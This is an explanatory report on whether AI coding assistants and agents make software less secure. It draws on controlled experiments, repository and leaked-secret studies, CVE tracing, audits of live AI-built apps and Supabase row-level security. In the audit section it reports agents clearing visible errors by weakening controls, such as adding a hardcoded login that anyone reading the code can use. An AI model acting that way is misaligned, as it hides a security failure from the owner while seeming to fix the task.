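The researchers conclude that Gemini cannot fully replace experience. But in their table, paid Gemini multiplied the same odds by 1.54, about as much as ten extra years of experience would, though this estimate is much less certain than the one for experience. The statistical model also doesn't measure whether Gemini helps beginners more than veterans, which someone would need to know before replacing experience with Gemini.

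### What 50 people per group can detect

A result that is not significant may mean that the assistant makes no difference, or that the experiment was too small to find one. A short calculation helps to tell these apart. With *n* people in each of two groups, and scores that typically vary by *s* around the average, the smallest true difference that an experiment will detect four times out of five is roughly

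2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

The standard deviation of scores in this experiment, *s*, was about 1.1 points. With 50 people per group, the smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect was 2.8 × 1.1 × 0.2, or about 0.6 points out of five. Both observed gains were smaller, at 0.45 points for paid Gemini and 0.26 for free Gemini. If the true gain from the paid version is 0.45, an experiment of this size would miss it about half the time. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.26 would take about 280 people per group.

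Gemini is unlikely to have made these applications much less secure. Given the spread of the scores, the plausible effect of paid Gemini ranges from no difference to 0.9 points better, and that of free Gemini from 0.15 points worse to about 0.7 better. But leaving out people whose applications didn't work may have made the groups less alike, since there were 12 in the free group, six in the group without AI and three in the paid group.

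Experiments need far larger samples to detect differences in rare flaws. If 5% of developers working without an assistant left a customer table open to strangers, and 10% of those working with one did, an experiment would need about 430 people per group to detect the difference. None of the five experiments had anywhere near that many.

### Copilot and two Java security interfaces

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional freelancers two Java tasks. Each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and the other without AI, so for each task 22 people used Copilot and 22 did not. The researchers told the freelancers they would assess the code for both function and security.

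One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone managed it, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. Three of the protections it needed have different defaults, and the defaults predict the mistakes far better than Copilot does:

| Protection | If the developer writes nothing | Wrong without Copilot | Wrong with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the server's certificate is valid | Java checks it | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
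| Refuse outdated encryption | Java may accept it | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Check that the certificate belongs to this server | Nobody checks it | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |

The other, harder task was to write a desktop program that got a user's permission, through Google's OAuth system, to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. Without Copilot, 10 of 22 people got it working, compared with 20 of 22 with Copilot. Every program the researchers assessed had serious flaws. For instance, they all lacked a standard safeguard against someone intercepting the code that grants access to the inbox.

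Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot had no significant effect on security and added no risk in their setting. That is correct for the share of programs with flaws, which could not have risen because it was 100% both with and without Copilot. But Copilot raised the number of working, insecure programs from 10 to 20, and people are much more likely to deploy a program that works. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the students' shopping lists.

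Although all the participants knew that security counted, only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed this when asked to double-check. The researchers later added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing server checks, but for the Gmail task it never mentioned several of the missing safeguards, including the one against interception.

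### Confidence

Perry and colleagues also reported the widely repeated finding that assistants make people overconfident. On every task, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among the Codex users, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the model more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, against 1.5 for those whose answers were secure. Trust may have stopped people from checking, or people who knew less about security may have both trusted the model more and made more mistakes.

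In later experiments, programmers were overconfident both with and without AI. The freelancers who worked without Gemini avoided fewer than two of the five flaws on average, yet rated the security of their code at 5.2 on a seven-point scale. Those with Gemini rated theirs at 5.4 or 5.5, and their code was, if anything, slightly better. In the Java experiment, people admitted that their solution was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it. This difference was in the same direction as the Codex result but was not significant. There is therefore strong evidence that programmers overrate their code, but only fairly weak evidence that assistants make this worse.

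*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines the same question through interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers. They trusted an assistant's security-critical code about as much as its routine code. The study had no group working without AI, so the engineers may treat code from colleagues or websites the same way.

### Why the results differ

The assistants changed a great deal between experiments, and Codex was worse at some things that Gemini was later good at. More people wrote database code open to SQL injection with Codex than without it, whichever of the paper's figures is right, while fewer did with Gemini. The people and tasks also differed, so this doesn't prove that better models caused the reversal. The reversal does fit the benchmarks, where models now usually avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography but still fail on cross-site scripting. All of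 these assistants, including GPT-4o, are far behind the models of late 2026.

The type of task also matters. The differences in the Codex experiment came from its Python and JavaScript tasks. Its one C task showed no clear effect, and neither did the two other early experiments, which used only C, so the three results are more consistent than their headline findings suggest.

The effect of instructions is harder to assess because no experiment varied them. Asare and colleagues, Jost and colleagues, and Mousavi and colleagues all told participants in every group that security mattered. Most real requests contain no such reminder, and a reminder could help one group more than the other. The Java experiment suggests that participants often don't pass the reminder on to the assistant.

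Egli and Balebako argue for matched comparisons of people and models, and want these to include people working with models. They call such comparisons "species-fair", a term from research on human and machine abilities. They built software to run them and tried it on 13 exercises, with five OpenAI models answering each one 60 times. Whether the code worked depended far more on the exercise than on the model, and the few security warnings were also concentrated in particular exercises. If this also holds for people, two experiments with a handful of tasks each could easily produce different results for the same assistant because their tasks differ.

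Their trial also shows how hard it is to compare people and models fairly. The models sometimes returned only the answer to an exercise, where a person would understand that it called for a program. The human solutions came mostly from a contest's top-ranked entrants, so all of them worked. Nobody has yet run the full comparison with recruited developers.

### The people and settings outside the experiments

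None of the five experiments included the steps that made Nadia's customer list public. Participants wrote functions or small applications and handed them in, without choosing a hosting platform, setting database grants or creating a bucket. The experiments also did little to test access rules within the program. The task in the Gemini experiment involved users deleting links from their own lists, but participants earned no point for preventing one user from deleting another's links. Asare and colleagues looked for authorization flaws and found two with Copilot and three without, too few to compare.

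The researchers also screened out people who could not program. Candidates had to understand a simple loop in one experiment, list Python among their skills in another, and have a year of Java experience in a third. One freelancer in the Gemini experiment, whose position was closer to Nadia's, trusted Gemini's code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure.

In these experiments, the assistant suggested code and a person decided what to keep. Asare and colleagues found that people accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions and edited about a fifth of those they accepted. In the Codex experiment, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the model had written. Someone using an autonomous agent may not make any such corrections. Current models probably need fewer corrections than Codex did, but none of the five experiments tested them working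 alone.

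## Commits, secrets and recorded vulnerabilities traced to AI

The experiments ended when participants handed in their code. Researchers who study public repositories look at code that people chose to keep, but they first have to work out which parts an AI wrote.

### The marks that AI tools leave

Developers save their work in commits. Each commit records the changed lines, the author's name and email address, and a short message. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace and checked samples by hand:

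| Trace | Example | Genuine in the latest sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account as author | Devin's bot account | 100% |
| A line in the commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | 90.5% |
| A tag after the developer's name | "(aider)" | 86.8% |
| A settings file for the tool | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% |

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that a settings file for an AI tool shows that someone prepared the project for the tool, but not that the tool wrote any particular line. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude settings file, 63.6% also had commits marked as Claude's.

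Searching for only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's work. By late 2025 Khosravani and Mockus had found 850,157 Claude Code commits, but only 28,154 (3.3%) came from Claude's own account. In another dataset, OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 pull requests but left traces in only 843 commits. Projects often merge a pull request as a single new commit, which removes the credit to Codex.

Users can also remove the marks. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line, Cursor lets them turn it off, and the editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. The researchers hid the marks and tried to recognise agents' commits from the remaining information. In a realistic mix, where about 6% of commits carried an agent's mark, only a third of the commits that the best detector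 flagged had one. The detector relied mainly on long commit messages and large changes rather than on the code itself.

Some AI-written commits carry no mark, so a count of marked commits is a minimum. Unmarked commits can also skew comparisons in either direction, because they are counted as human. Suppose 3% of AI commits and 1% of human commits leak a password. If AI wrote a quarter of the commits counted as human, that group's rate rises to 1.5%, and AI commits appear twice as likely to leak a password instead of three times. This assumes that marked and unmarked AI commits are equally safe. If careful professionals remove the marks and beginners leave them in, the comparison could exaggerate the gap instead.

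### Files that credit ChatGPT

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". They found 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then dropped 586 where the phrase was not in a comment. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, found at least one weakness from the CWE catalogue in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. For ChatGPT and Copilot, the two tools with enough files to compare, the share of files with a weakness was 16% to 19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 3% to 7% in TypeScript.

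More than nine in ten of the files credited ChatGPT, so the results mostly describe the models of 2023. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below a comment crediting an AI as the AI's work. But the first flaw typically came 43 lines below the nearest credit, so a person may have written the flaw or some of the lines in between. A comment such as "use ChatGPT to translate this" could also describe what a program does rather than who wrote it, although they checked a sample of their search results by hand. They acknowledge that people who credit an AI may more often be students or beginners.

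The study also ranks the tools by lines of code per flaw, but the ranking is doubtful. It rates Copilot's Python as much safer than ChatGPT's, with one flaw per 1,739 lines compared with one per 399. But dividing the paper's total lines by its total flaws gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT. The same calculation also reverses the order for JavaScript and TypeScript.

Schreiber and Tippe had no human-written files for comparison, so their 12.1% figure can't show whether ChatGPT made the code less secure. Khosravani and Mockus compared AI and human commits in the same projects, but they counted bugs of every kind, not only security bugs. Each time a human fixed a bug, they checked who had made the previous change to that file. If an agent made 10% of a project's commits, it would have made that previous change about 10% of the time by chance. Claude Code had made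 it a third as often as expected by chance, and two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, about 40% and 60% as often.

This is some evidence against agents creating more bugs, but Khosravani and Mockus call it the weakest of their quality measures. Their data was missing between 15% and 46% of recent commits, so the change they identified as the previous one was often not the actual previous change. They also counted only fixes by humans. In these projects, 55% of Claude Code's commits looked like bug fixes, so an agent may have fixed many of its own mistakes without those fixes being counted.

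### Leaked passwords and keys

Nadia's application needs a key to reach her database. If the agent writes the key into the code and she publishes the code on GitHub, anyone can copy the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) compares how often credentials leak this way with and without Claude Code. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked credentials, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

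The company scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and identified Claude Code's work by the co-author line in the message:

| Period | Claude Code commits | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 3.2% with a leak | 1.5% of all commits | 2.1 |
| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 | About 13 per 1,000 | 2.4 |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 | About the same | 1 |

The yearly rate for Claude Code is higher than the rate in its worst month, which is impossible if both measure the same thing. December accounted for 2.16 million of its roughly 7.8 million commits that year, so the monthly figures imply a yearly rate of at most about 2.6%. The 1.5% is probably the number of secrets per commit rather than the share of commits that leaked one, because it equals the year's 28.65 million leaked secrets divided by all commits. That calculation counts a commit with five secrets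 five times.

Commit size accounts for much of the gap. From April until late in the year, when the sizes evened out, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. Even at the August peak, when its commits leaked secrets 2.4 times as often as human ones, the ratio per line would be only about 1.2. Line count is an imperfect measure, though, because a project needs roughly one key for each outside service, however long its code is.

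Developers' experience probably matters too. By GitGuardian's count, 54% of developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. In a press release, GitGuardian (2026) suggests that less experienced developers may ignore an AI's warnings or ask it to include a key, but it did not publish a comparison of beginners who use AI with beginners who don't. The type of project may also matter. Leaks of Supabase credentials grew elevenfold in 2025 and leaks of keys for AI services grew by 81%, which suggests that many leaks came from new applications connected to several outside services. If people use Claude Code more for such applications than for maintaining old software, its commits will contain more keys to leak.

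GitGuardian links the decline after August to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. A better model may have helped, but the decline began before the release, and the users also changed. Claude Code's monthly commits grew from 22 in January to more than two million in December. A fair test would compare the same developers' commits with and without the tool, in the same projects.

All of this evidence comes from public code, and companies' private code may be worse. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, but it did not break down the internal figure by AI use.

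Counts from inside a company need the same care. If developers with an assistant write four times as much code, their company's scanner can report four times as many findings even if the rate per line hasn't changed. The security team still has to deal with all of them. If the company also bought a better scanner that year, some of the rise may come from the new scanner.

### From a recorded vulnerability back to a commit

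Scanner findings and leaked keys are not always exploitable. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts instead from vulnerabilities that someone has reported publicly, most of which have a CVE number, and looks for those that AI introduced. The project's software works in four steps, according to Vibe Security Radar's description of its method:

1. It finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
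2. It traces the affected lines back to the commits that last changed them.
3. It checks those commits for marks left by any of 40 AI tools.
4. A language model judges whether a marked commit actually caused the vulnerability.

The Radar found six such CVEs in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's dashboard lists 78 from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated high or critical.

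Some of these vulnerabilities are insecure defaults in the strict sense. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, has a chat plugin that owners can restrict to a list of approved users. If an owner turned on the restriction but left the list empty, the plugin let in anyone who could message it. Another program, qui, trusted requests from any website.

The 78 are a minimum, because only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the team scanned had a fix to trace, and many AI commits are not labeled as such. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed heavily vibe-coded, but that the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20. From projects like this, Zhao estimated the true number at five to ten times the count. Zhao also warned against using the count to calculate AI's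 share of vulnerabilities, since the remaining cases are not known to be human-written.

The tracing can also identify the wrong commit. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes this kind of automatic tracing as unreliable. Access control flaws are especially hard to trace because they are often missing rules. If the fix only adds a check, there may be no faulty line to trace back, and the nearest old line may come from an unrelated commit. The language model in the last step should catch some of these errors.

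CVEs could have risen sharply from January to March without AI code becoming more dangerous. In projects with at least one marked AI commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that the AI share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. That fourfold growth could explain much of the sixfold increase in CVEs, although many of the flaws must date from earlier commits. Attention to a single project can also change the total. OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January, according to GitGuardian, and it accounts for five of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the Radar's dashboard.

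### The record number of CVEs in 2026

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. A CVE number records when someone reported a flaw, not when someone wrote it, so the increase alone doesn't show that AI-written code is less secure.

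AI tools now find old flaws in large numbers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributes the volume to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Much of Microsoft's software is older than any coding assistant. A flaw that a programmer wrote in 2009 and a model found in 2026 counts toward the 2026 total, and fixing it makes the software safer.

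Some of the recorded flaws do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that JFrog, which sells software security tools, examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

By March, the Radar had scanned about 11,200 advisories that had a fix to trace. Even if Zhao's highest estimate is right and all of the missing cases belong to this group, AI-written code would account for roughly 780 of them, or 7%. That is far too few to double the yearly total, though AI's share of new code has grown since then.

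## Audits of AI-built applications that are live

A flaw in a website that one business runs for itself rarely gets a CVE number, so applications like Nadia's hardly appear in the public record of vulnerabilities. Finding out how secure they are requires an audit. In the main one so far, Deng and colleagues audited 200 live applications built almost entirely by AI agents.

### Choosing the applications

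They first searched GitHub for traces of two tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves a settings folder named `.claude` in a project. Lovable, a website that builds applications from a description, adds a line to the web page listing Lovable as its author. The search found 74,800 projects.

Deng and colleagues first removed projects that were very small, very large, barely documented or meant only as examples. They then kept a project only if an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. In projects below the 90% threshold, they found a good deal of human-written logic.

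| Step | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Documented applications of moderate size | 38,078 |
| At least 90% AI-written | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Web applications with a working public address | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

The 90% rule relies on the marks that AI tools leave in commits, so it excludes applications whose owners turn those marks off. It also doesn't detect when a person rewrote some code and let the agent commit it.

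The AI agents Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and GitHub Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex) audited the 200 applications. They used two sets of instructions, one from OpenAI and the other a popular collection that also uses conventional scanners. Using models from two vendors is sensible because a model may overlook the same problems when it audits code as when it writes it.

To check whether a reported flaw was exploitable, another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point in the code, then tried to send the live application a harmless request that would succeed only if the flaw was real. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining reports and confirmed 1,186 flaws.

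These flaws had reached running systems, but "live" means only that the address worked. Some of the 200 applications may be demonstrations with no users and no data worth stealing. Others were clearly in real use, such as a healthcare provider's application that exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control. The researchers also found a command injection flaw that gave an attacker full control of a server.

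### How common the flaws were

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw and 64% had at least one access-control flaw. The researchers rated about two thirds of all the flaws high or critical in severity. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points for the 91% figure and seven for the 64% figure. Both margins apply only to the 984 live applications that the sample came from.

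An earlier version of the paper drew its 200 applications from a larger collection of 10,517 and reported 1,471 flaws. The share of applications with at least one flaw was almost the same, at 90%, but the share with an access-control flaw differed, at 75.5%. The finding that nearly every such application has a flaw therefore seems solid, but the counts for particular types of flaw are less certain.

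The earlier version also reports that the median project had 8,351 lines of code and only 9.8 days between its first and last commits. Deng and colleagues infer that few people reviewed the code before release. That is likely, but the dates alone don't prove it.

### Code, settings and missing database rules

Only 135 of the 1,186 flaws (11.4%) were in configuration files. The rest were in server or browser code, including all but one of the 339 access-control flaws.

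Most of the configuration flaws are probably very different from an open storage bucket. In the earlier version of the paper, 130 of 180 configuration flaws were "cryptographic failures", a category that often involves exposed keys and passwords, and only six concerned access control.

The category names can also mislead. Deng and colleagues sorted flaws by type using a list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes the ten main security risks for web applications. A flaw of the type "security misconfiguration" need not be in a configuration file. In the earlier version, 45 of the 72 misconfigurations were in server code. For example, a program can start Flask in debug mode with a line of its own code.

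These results make the history of open buckets a limited guide to AI-built applications. A bucket becomes public through a grant of access, and AWS can block such grants for all new buckets with one change to its defaults. The hosting company has no similar setting for the web shop that lets Ben open a stranger's invoice. The shop's own code has to check who owns invoice 1042, because the hosting company doesn't know. Safer platform defaults would not fix most flaws of this kind.

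Outsiders can also count public buckets more easily than access-control flaws. Researchers can test millions of buckets automatically, but to find the invoice flaw, an auditor needs an account at the shop and has to understand what the shop is for. The published rates measure different things. Datadog's 1.48% is the share of buckets that are public, including those meant to be, whereas the 64% is the share of applications in which experts confirmed at least one access-control flaw. A single application may have dozens of addresses where a check could be missing.

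Nadia's open table is harder to classify because the row-level security it lacked is a database setting, but an agent can write it in the same files as the rest of the database code. Deng and colleagues don't state where they counted such cases. They did consider database rules, since the earlier version's list of false alarms includes findings where row-level security already made up for a missing application check.

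Only one access-control flaw appears under configuration, so nearly all of the missing database rules classed as access-control flaws must be among the 338 access-control flaws in server and browser code. The 11.4% is therefore not the share of flaws that a safer platform default could have prevented. If a third of those 338 flaws were missing database rules, settings would account for about 21% of all flaws. Internet scans that look only for open databases measure this part of the problem more directly.

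The share also depends on which omissions count as flaws. The earlier version set aside missing security headers (instructions that make a visitor's browser apply extra protections), and missing limits on how often a visitor can send requests unless an attacker could exploit them directly. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), a study of generated applications in two variants, counted missing headers, along with two container settings that were the same in both variants because of how the researchers ran them. As a result, 48 of its 75 confirmed findings (64%) were misconfigurations and 11 were access-control flaws. But 46 of the findings were low in severity, so much of the difference between the 11% and 64% shares probably comes from missing hardening, as in the scans of cloud templates.

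### Eight ways the flaws arose

To find out why each flaw was there, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and the commits that produced it. Each wrote a short explanation without using a fixed list, and they then merged their explanations into eight "failure modes":

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of flaws | Share in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rule | Safe code needs a rule that the request doesn't mention | 55.5% | 43.9% |
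| Design for a demo | The agent picks something that is only good enough to show | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Fix with a side effect | The agent clears an error by weakening a control | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Step left to the user | Safety depends on something the user must do | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Insecure instruction | The agent follows an unsafe request | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Incomplete change | The agent adds a protection in some places but not others | Part of the remaining 14.6% | 12.6% |
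| Forgotten task | Temporary code stays in the released application | Part of the remaining 14.6% | 6.9% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | Part of the remaining 14.6% | 0.6% |

The hidden rules are often basic. In a message-board application, requesting one web address recalculated the trending hashtags and saved the result. The agent had not restricted who could make that request, so anyone on the internet could change the site's statistics. The page still displayed the right hashtags, so the owner had no reason to suspect a problem.

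An application designed for a demonstration can leave access rules under the visitor's control. In one application, the login page saved the user's details in the browser, including whether the user was an administrator, and the application trusted what was saved there. Since people can edit what their browser stores, any user could make themselves an administrator.

Fixes with side effects start from an error that the user can see. When Supabase logins stopped working in one project, the agent added a second login that accepted one hardcoded email address and password, and noted in a comment that the normal login was broken. This restored the owner's access but also let anyone who read the code log in.

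Some of the steps left to users involve literal insecure defaults. The message board needed secret keys, which its owner was supposed to supply as settings on the server. If the owner supplied none, the application ran normally on publicly known default values. If it had refused to start without its own keys, the owner would have noticed they were missing, just as Nadia would notice a missing grant under Supabase's new default.

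The three remaining modes show agents losing track of the project or inventing parts of it:

- In one application, an agent wrote a check for an access key and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left 11 older ones unprotected.
- Another application looked up a visitor's email address and logged them in without checking the password, because a note in the code had put off that check until later.
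- A third called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The program caught the resulting error and carried on without effective encryption.

The failure modes are useful for choosing remedies, and Deng and colleagues tested a few remedies by replaying some of the flaws. But the researchers had to infer the causes from finished code, usually without the prompts. A missing check could reflect a hidden rule, a shortcut for a demonstration or a task that the agent forgot, and the code looks the same unless a comment gives the reason. "Hidden security rule" is the natural label when there is no such comment, which may be partly why it is the largest group. The share of fixes with side effects fell from 14.5% to 8.4% between the two versions of the paper, which may be because the applications changed or because the researchers classified the flaws differently.

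People also miss unstated rules. In the Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues, 96% of the applications that freelancers built without AI were open to cross-site request forgery. The 55.5% therefore describes how AI-built applications go wrong, but doesn't show that a person would have followed those rules.

### What other audits found

The security company Xint had AI build or rework three applications, then scanned each for 30 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*. Two were new, one built from a careful specification and the other from a casual request. The third was Gnuboard7, an existing program that the company moved to a modern framework and asked an AI to make more secure. None was a live application with its own users. Xint sells automated security testing, so it benefits if people worry about such flaws.

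Its scans found 434 exploitable flaws, far more per application than the six or so that Deng and colleagues confirmed. The most common type, with 93 flaws, let an attacker overload the application or run up its costs, usually because the application didn't limit requests. The earlier version of Deng and colleagues' paper mostly excluded missing limits. Authorization flaws came second, with 88. Insecure defaults made up 17 of the 23 critical findings, including 11 hard-coded or default secrets and six debug modes that let an attacker run commands.

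Xint concludes that AI handles detailed permissions well in small applications but loses track of them in large ones. Flaws that let one user reach another's data made up 11% of the 196 flaws in the two new applications and 28% of the 238 in Gnuboard7. That conclusion rests on one large application, which also differed from the others in its age and human-written origins. Deng and colleagues found more flaws of all kinds in larger applications, but that is partly because larger applications have more code.

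The audits had different results for injection flaws, such as SQL injection. Xint expected many but found hardly any, which it attributes to better models. Deng and colleagues rank injection among the most common types. The applications they audited came from many owners and had accumulated over time, while Xint built its own for the test, so newer models could explain the difference. But Deng and colleagues also count cross-site scripting as injection, and models still often fail to prevent it in benchmarks.

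Unchecked scanner counts are much less reliable. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one AI-based scanner over seven of their own prototypes and reported 970 security issues, 801 of them high severity. That is about 139 per prototype, although the largest had only 6,000 lines of code. They don't describe checking whether the findings were real. Deng and colleagues started with about 56 raw reports per application and had fewer than six left after merging and checking them.

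### The missing human comparison

None of these audits includes a matched group of applications built without AI. The earlier version of Deng and colleagues' audit instead compared its results with OWASP figures, most of which predate vibe coding. OWASP reported an incidence rate of 3.74% for broken access control. The audit found it in 75.5% of applications, about 20 times that rate, and the researchers concluded that vibe-coded applications have much higher rates of flaws than software developed by people.

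That conclusion doesn't follow, because OWASP's rate is an average over the separate weakness types in a category, whereas Deng and colleagues counted an application if it had any flaw in the category. If a category contained 40 types, and each occurred independently in 3.74% of applications, then 1 − 0.9626⁴⁰, or about 78%, of applications would have at least one. This difference in counting could explain the whole twentyfold gap. The testers, their tools and the kinds of software also differed, and OWASP's contributors did not run four AI audits on every application.

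A fair comparison would also have to separate owners like Nadia, who could not have built an application without AI, from programmers who used Claude Code to save time. A project's commits don't show which kind of owner it had.

The nearest evidence with a human comparison comes from commits rather than live applications. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers had installed a tool that records which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. The researchers ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after a commit and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared:

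| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, at least 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced almost four times as many findings per line as human-written ones. Commits that people and agents wrote together had a rate only slightly above the human one, and practically the same rate after subtracting fixes. This suggests that the amount of human involvement matters more than whether someone uses an agent.

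But developers chose when to leave the work to the agent, and they may have done so more often for new web applications than for documentation or careful repairs. New web applications give a scanner more to flag. Nobody checked whether the findings were exploitable. The "person alone" group also had access to AI, since its developers could use an agent for explanations and debugging.

The study's human rate may also be misleadingly low. The overall rate, 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, is barely above it. If Baumann and colleagues calculated the overall rate by dividing all findings by all lines, vibe-coded commits can account for at most about 6% of the added lines, even though 41% of sessions were vibe coding. The other commits must then have been far larger or more numerous. Some may have added copied or automatically generated files, in which a scanner finds few problems per line, and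 these would lower the human rate.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) compared known vulnerabilities in repositories and found smaller differences. Vulnerabilities introduced by AI were about as severe as those introduced by people, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones, which may be because people use AI more for web software. These figures describe existing vulnerabilities and don't measure how often AI or people introduce them.

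*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that repository studies don't compare each piece of AI code with a human version that does the same job. Audits of live applications don't make this comparison either. Deng and colleagues provide good evidence that open-source web applications built with Claude Code or Lovable usually go online with serious flaws. They studied only those two tools, and the results may not apply to other builders, private code, or companies where someone reviews the agent's work before release.

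## Incidents and internet scans of AI-built applications

Deng and colleagues needed experts to confirm each flaw in their 200 applications. An internet scan can cover thousands of applications, but it finds only faults that are visible from outside, such as a database table without proper row-level security. The same fault caused a widely reported incident at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

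Single incidents show little about how often live applications fail. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) stopped adding such failures to their review, *Vibe Coding*, once they saw a pattern, so their collection shows that the failures happen but can't be used to estimate their frequency.

### Why a public key can be harmless

Suppose Nadia adds a page where customers log in to follow their repairs. In many AI-built applications, code in the customer's browser sends requests straight to the database's API. Each request includes a key that is part of the web page, so any visitor can copy it. Supabase calls it the publishable key, or the "anon key" in older projects.

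On its own, this key only identifies the project and marks the sender as an anonymous visitor. When a customer logs in, Supabase's software adds a signed token containing the customer's user ID. If row-level security is on, the database checks each row against the table's rules, called policies, before returning it. Supabase's *Securing your data* therefore describes the key as safe to expose when row-level security is on.

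This code would protect Nadia's table of repairs. It is adapted from an example in Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025):

```
alter table public.repairs enable row level security;

create policy "Customers see their own repairs"
  on public.repairs
  for select
  to authenticated
  using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
```

The first statement turns on row-level security, so the API returns only rows that a policy permits. The second statement adds a policy for reading (`select`) that applies to logged-in users (`authenticated`). For each row, the condition after `using` compares the user ID from the token (`auth.uid()`) with the owner recorded in the row (`customer_id`). If Ben requests the whole table, he gets only his own repairs. Customers can't add, change or delete rows because no policy covers those actions.

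If the grants let visitors reach the table, the result depends on the rules:

| Row-level security | A stranger with the public key can read | Ben, logged in, can read |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Every row | Every row |
| On, no policy | Nothing | Nothing |
| On, the policy above | Nothing | His own repairs |
| On, a policy for everyone with the condition `true` | Every row | Every row |

The last row of the table describes a database table that looks protected, because it has row-level security and a policy, but is still open. Data can be exposed in other ways too. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a view (a saved query that works like a table) ignores the policies by default, so a view of a protected table can return every row. Policies also apply to whole rows and can't hide a single column, so Palmer advises keeping sensitive details in a separate table. Each project also has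 a secret service key that bypasses row-level security and should never appear in a web page.

When Palmer was writing in 2025, Supabase enabled row-level security by default for tables created by hand in its dashboard editor, but not for tables created with SQL commands, which is how agents usually create them. AWS's public access block had the same gap until 2023.

### CVE-2025-48757 and the dispute over responsibility

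On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, examined Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Linkable was built with Lovable, an application builder that competes with Replit. Changing one of the site's database requests returned the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and temporarily took the site down.

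Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, next tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. They got the list of projects from the showcase's database, which also lacked row-level security. Their script opened each project's home page, recorded its requests to outside services and changed each request to ask for all the data. It found 303 badly protected endpoints in 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for other services.

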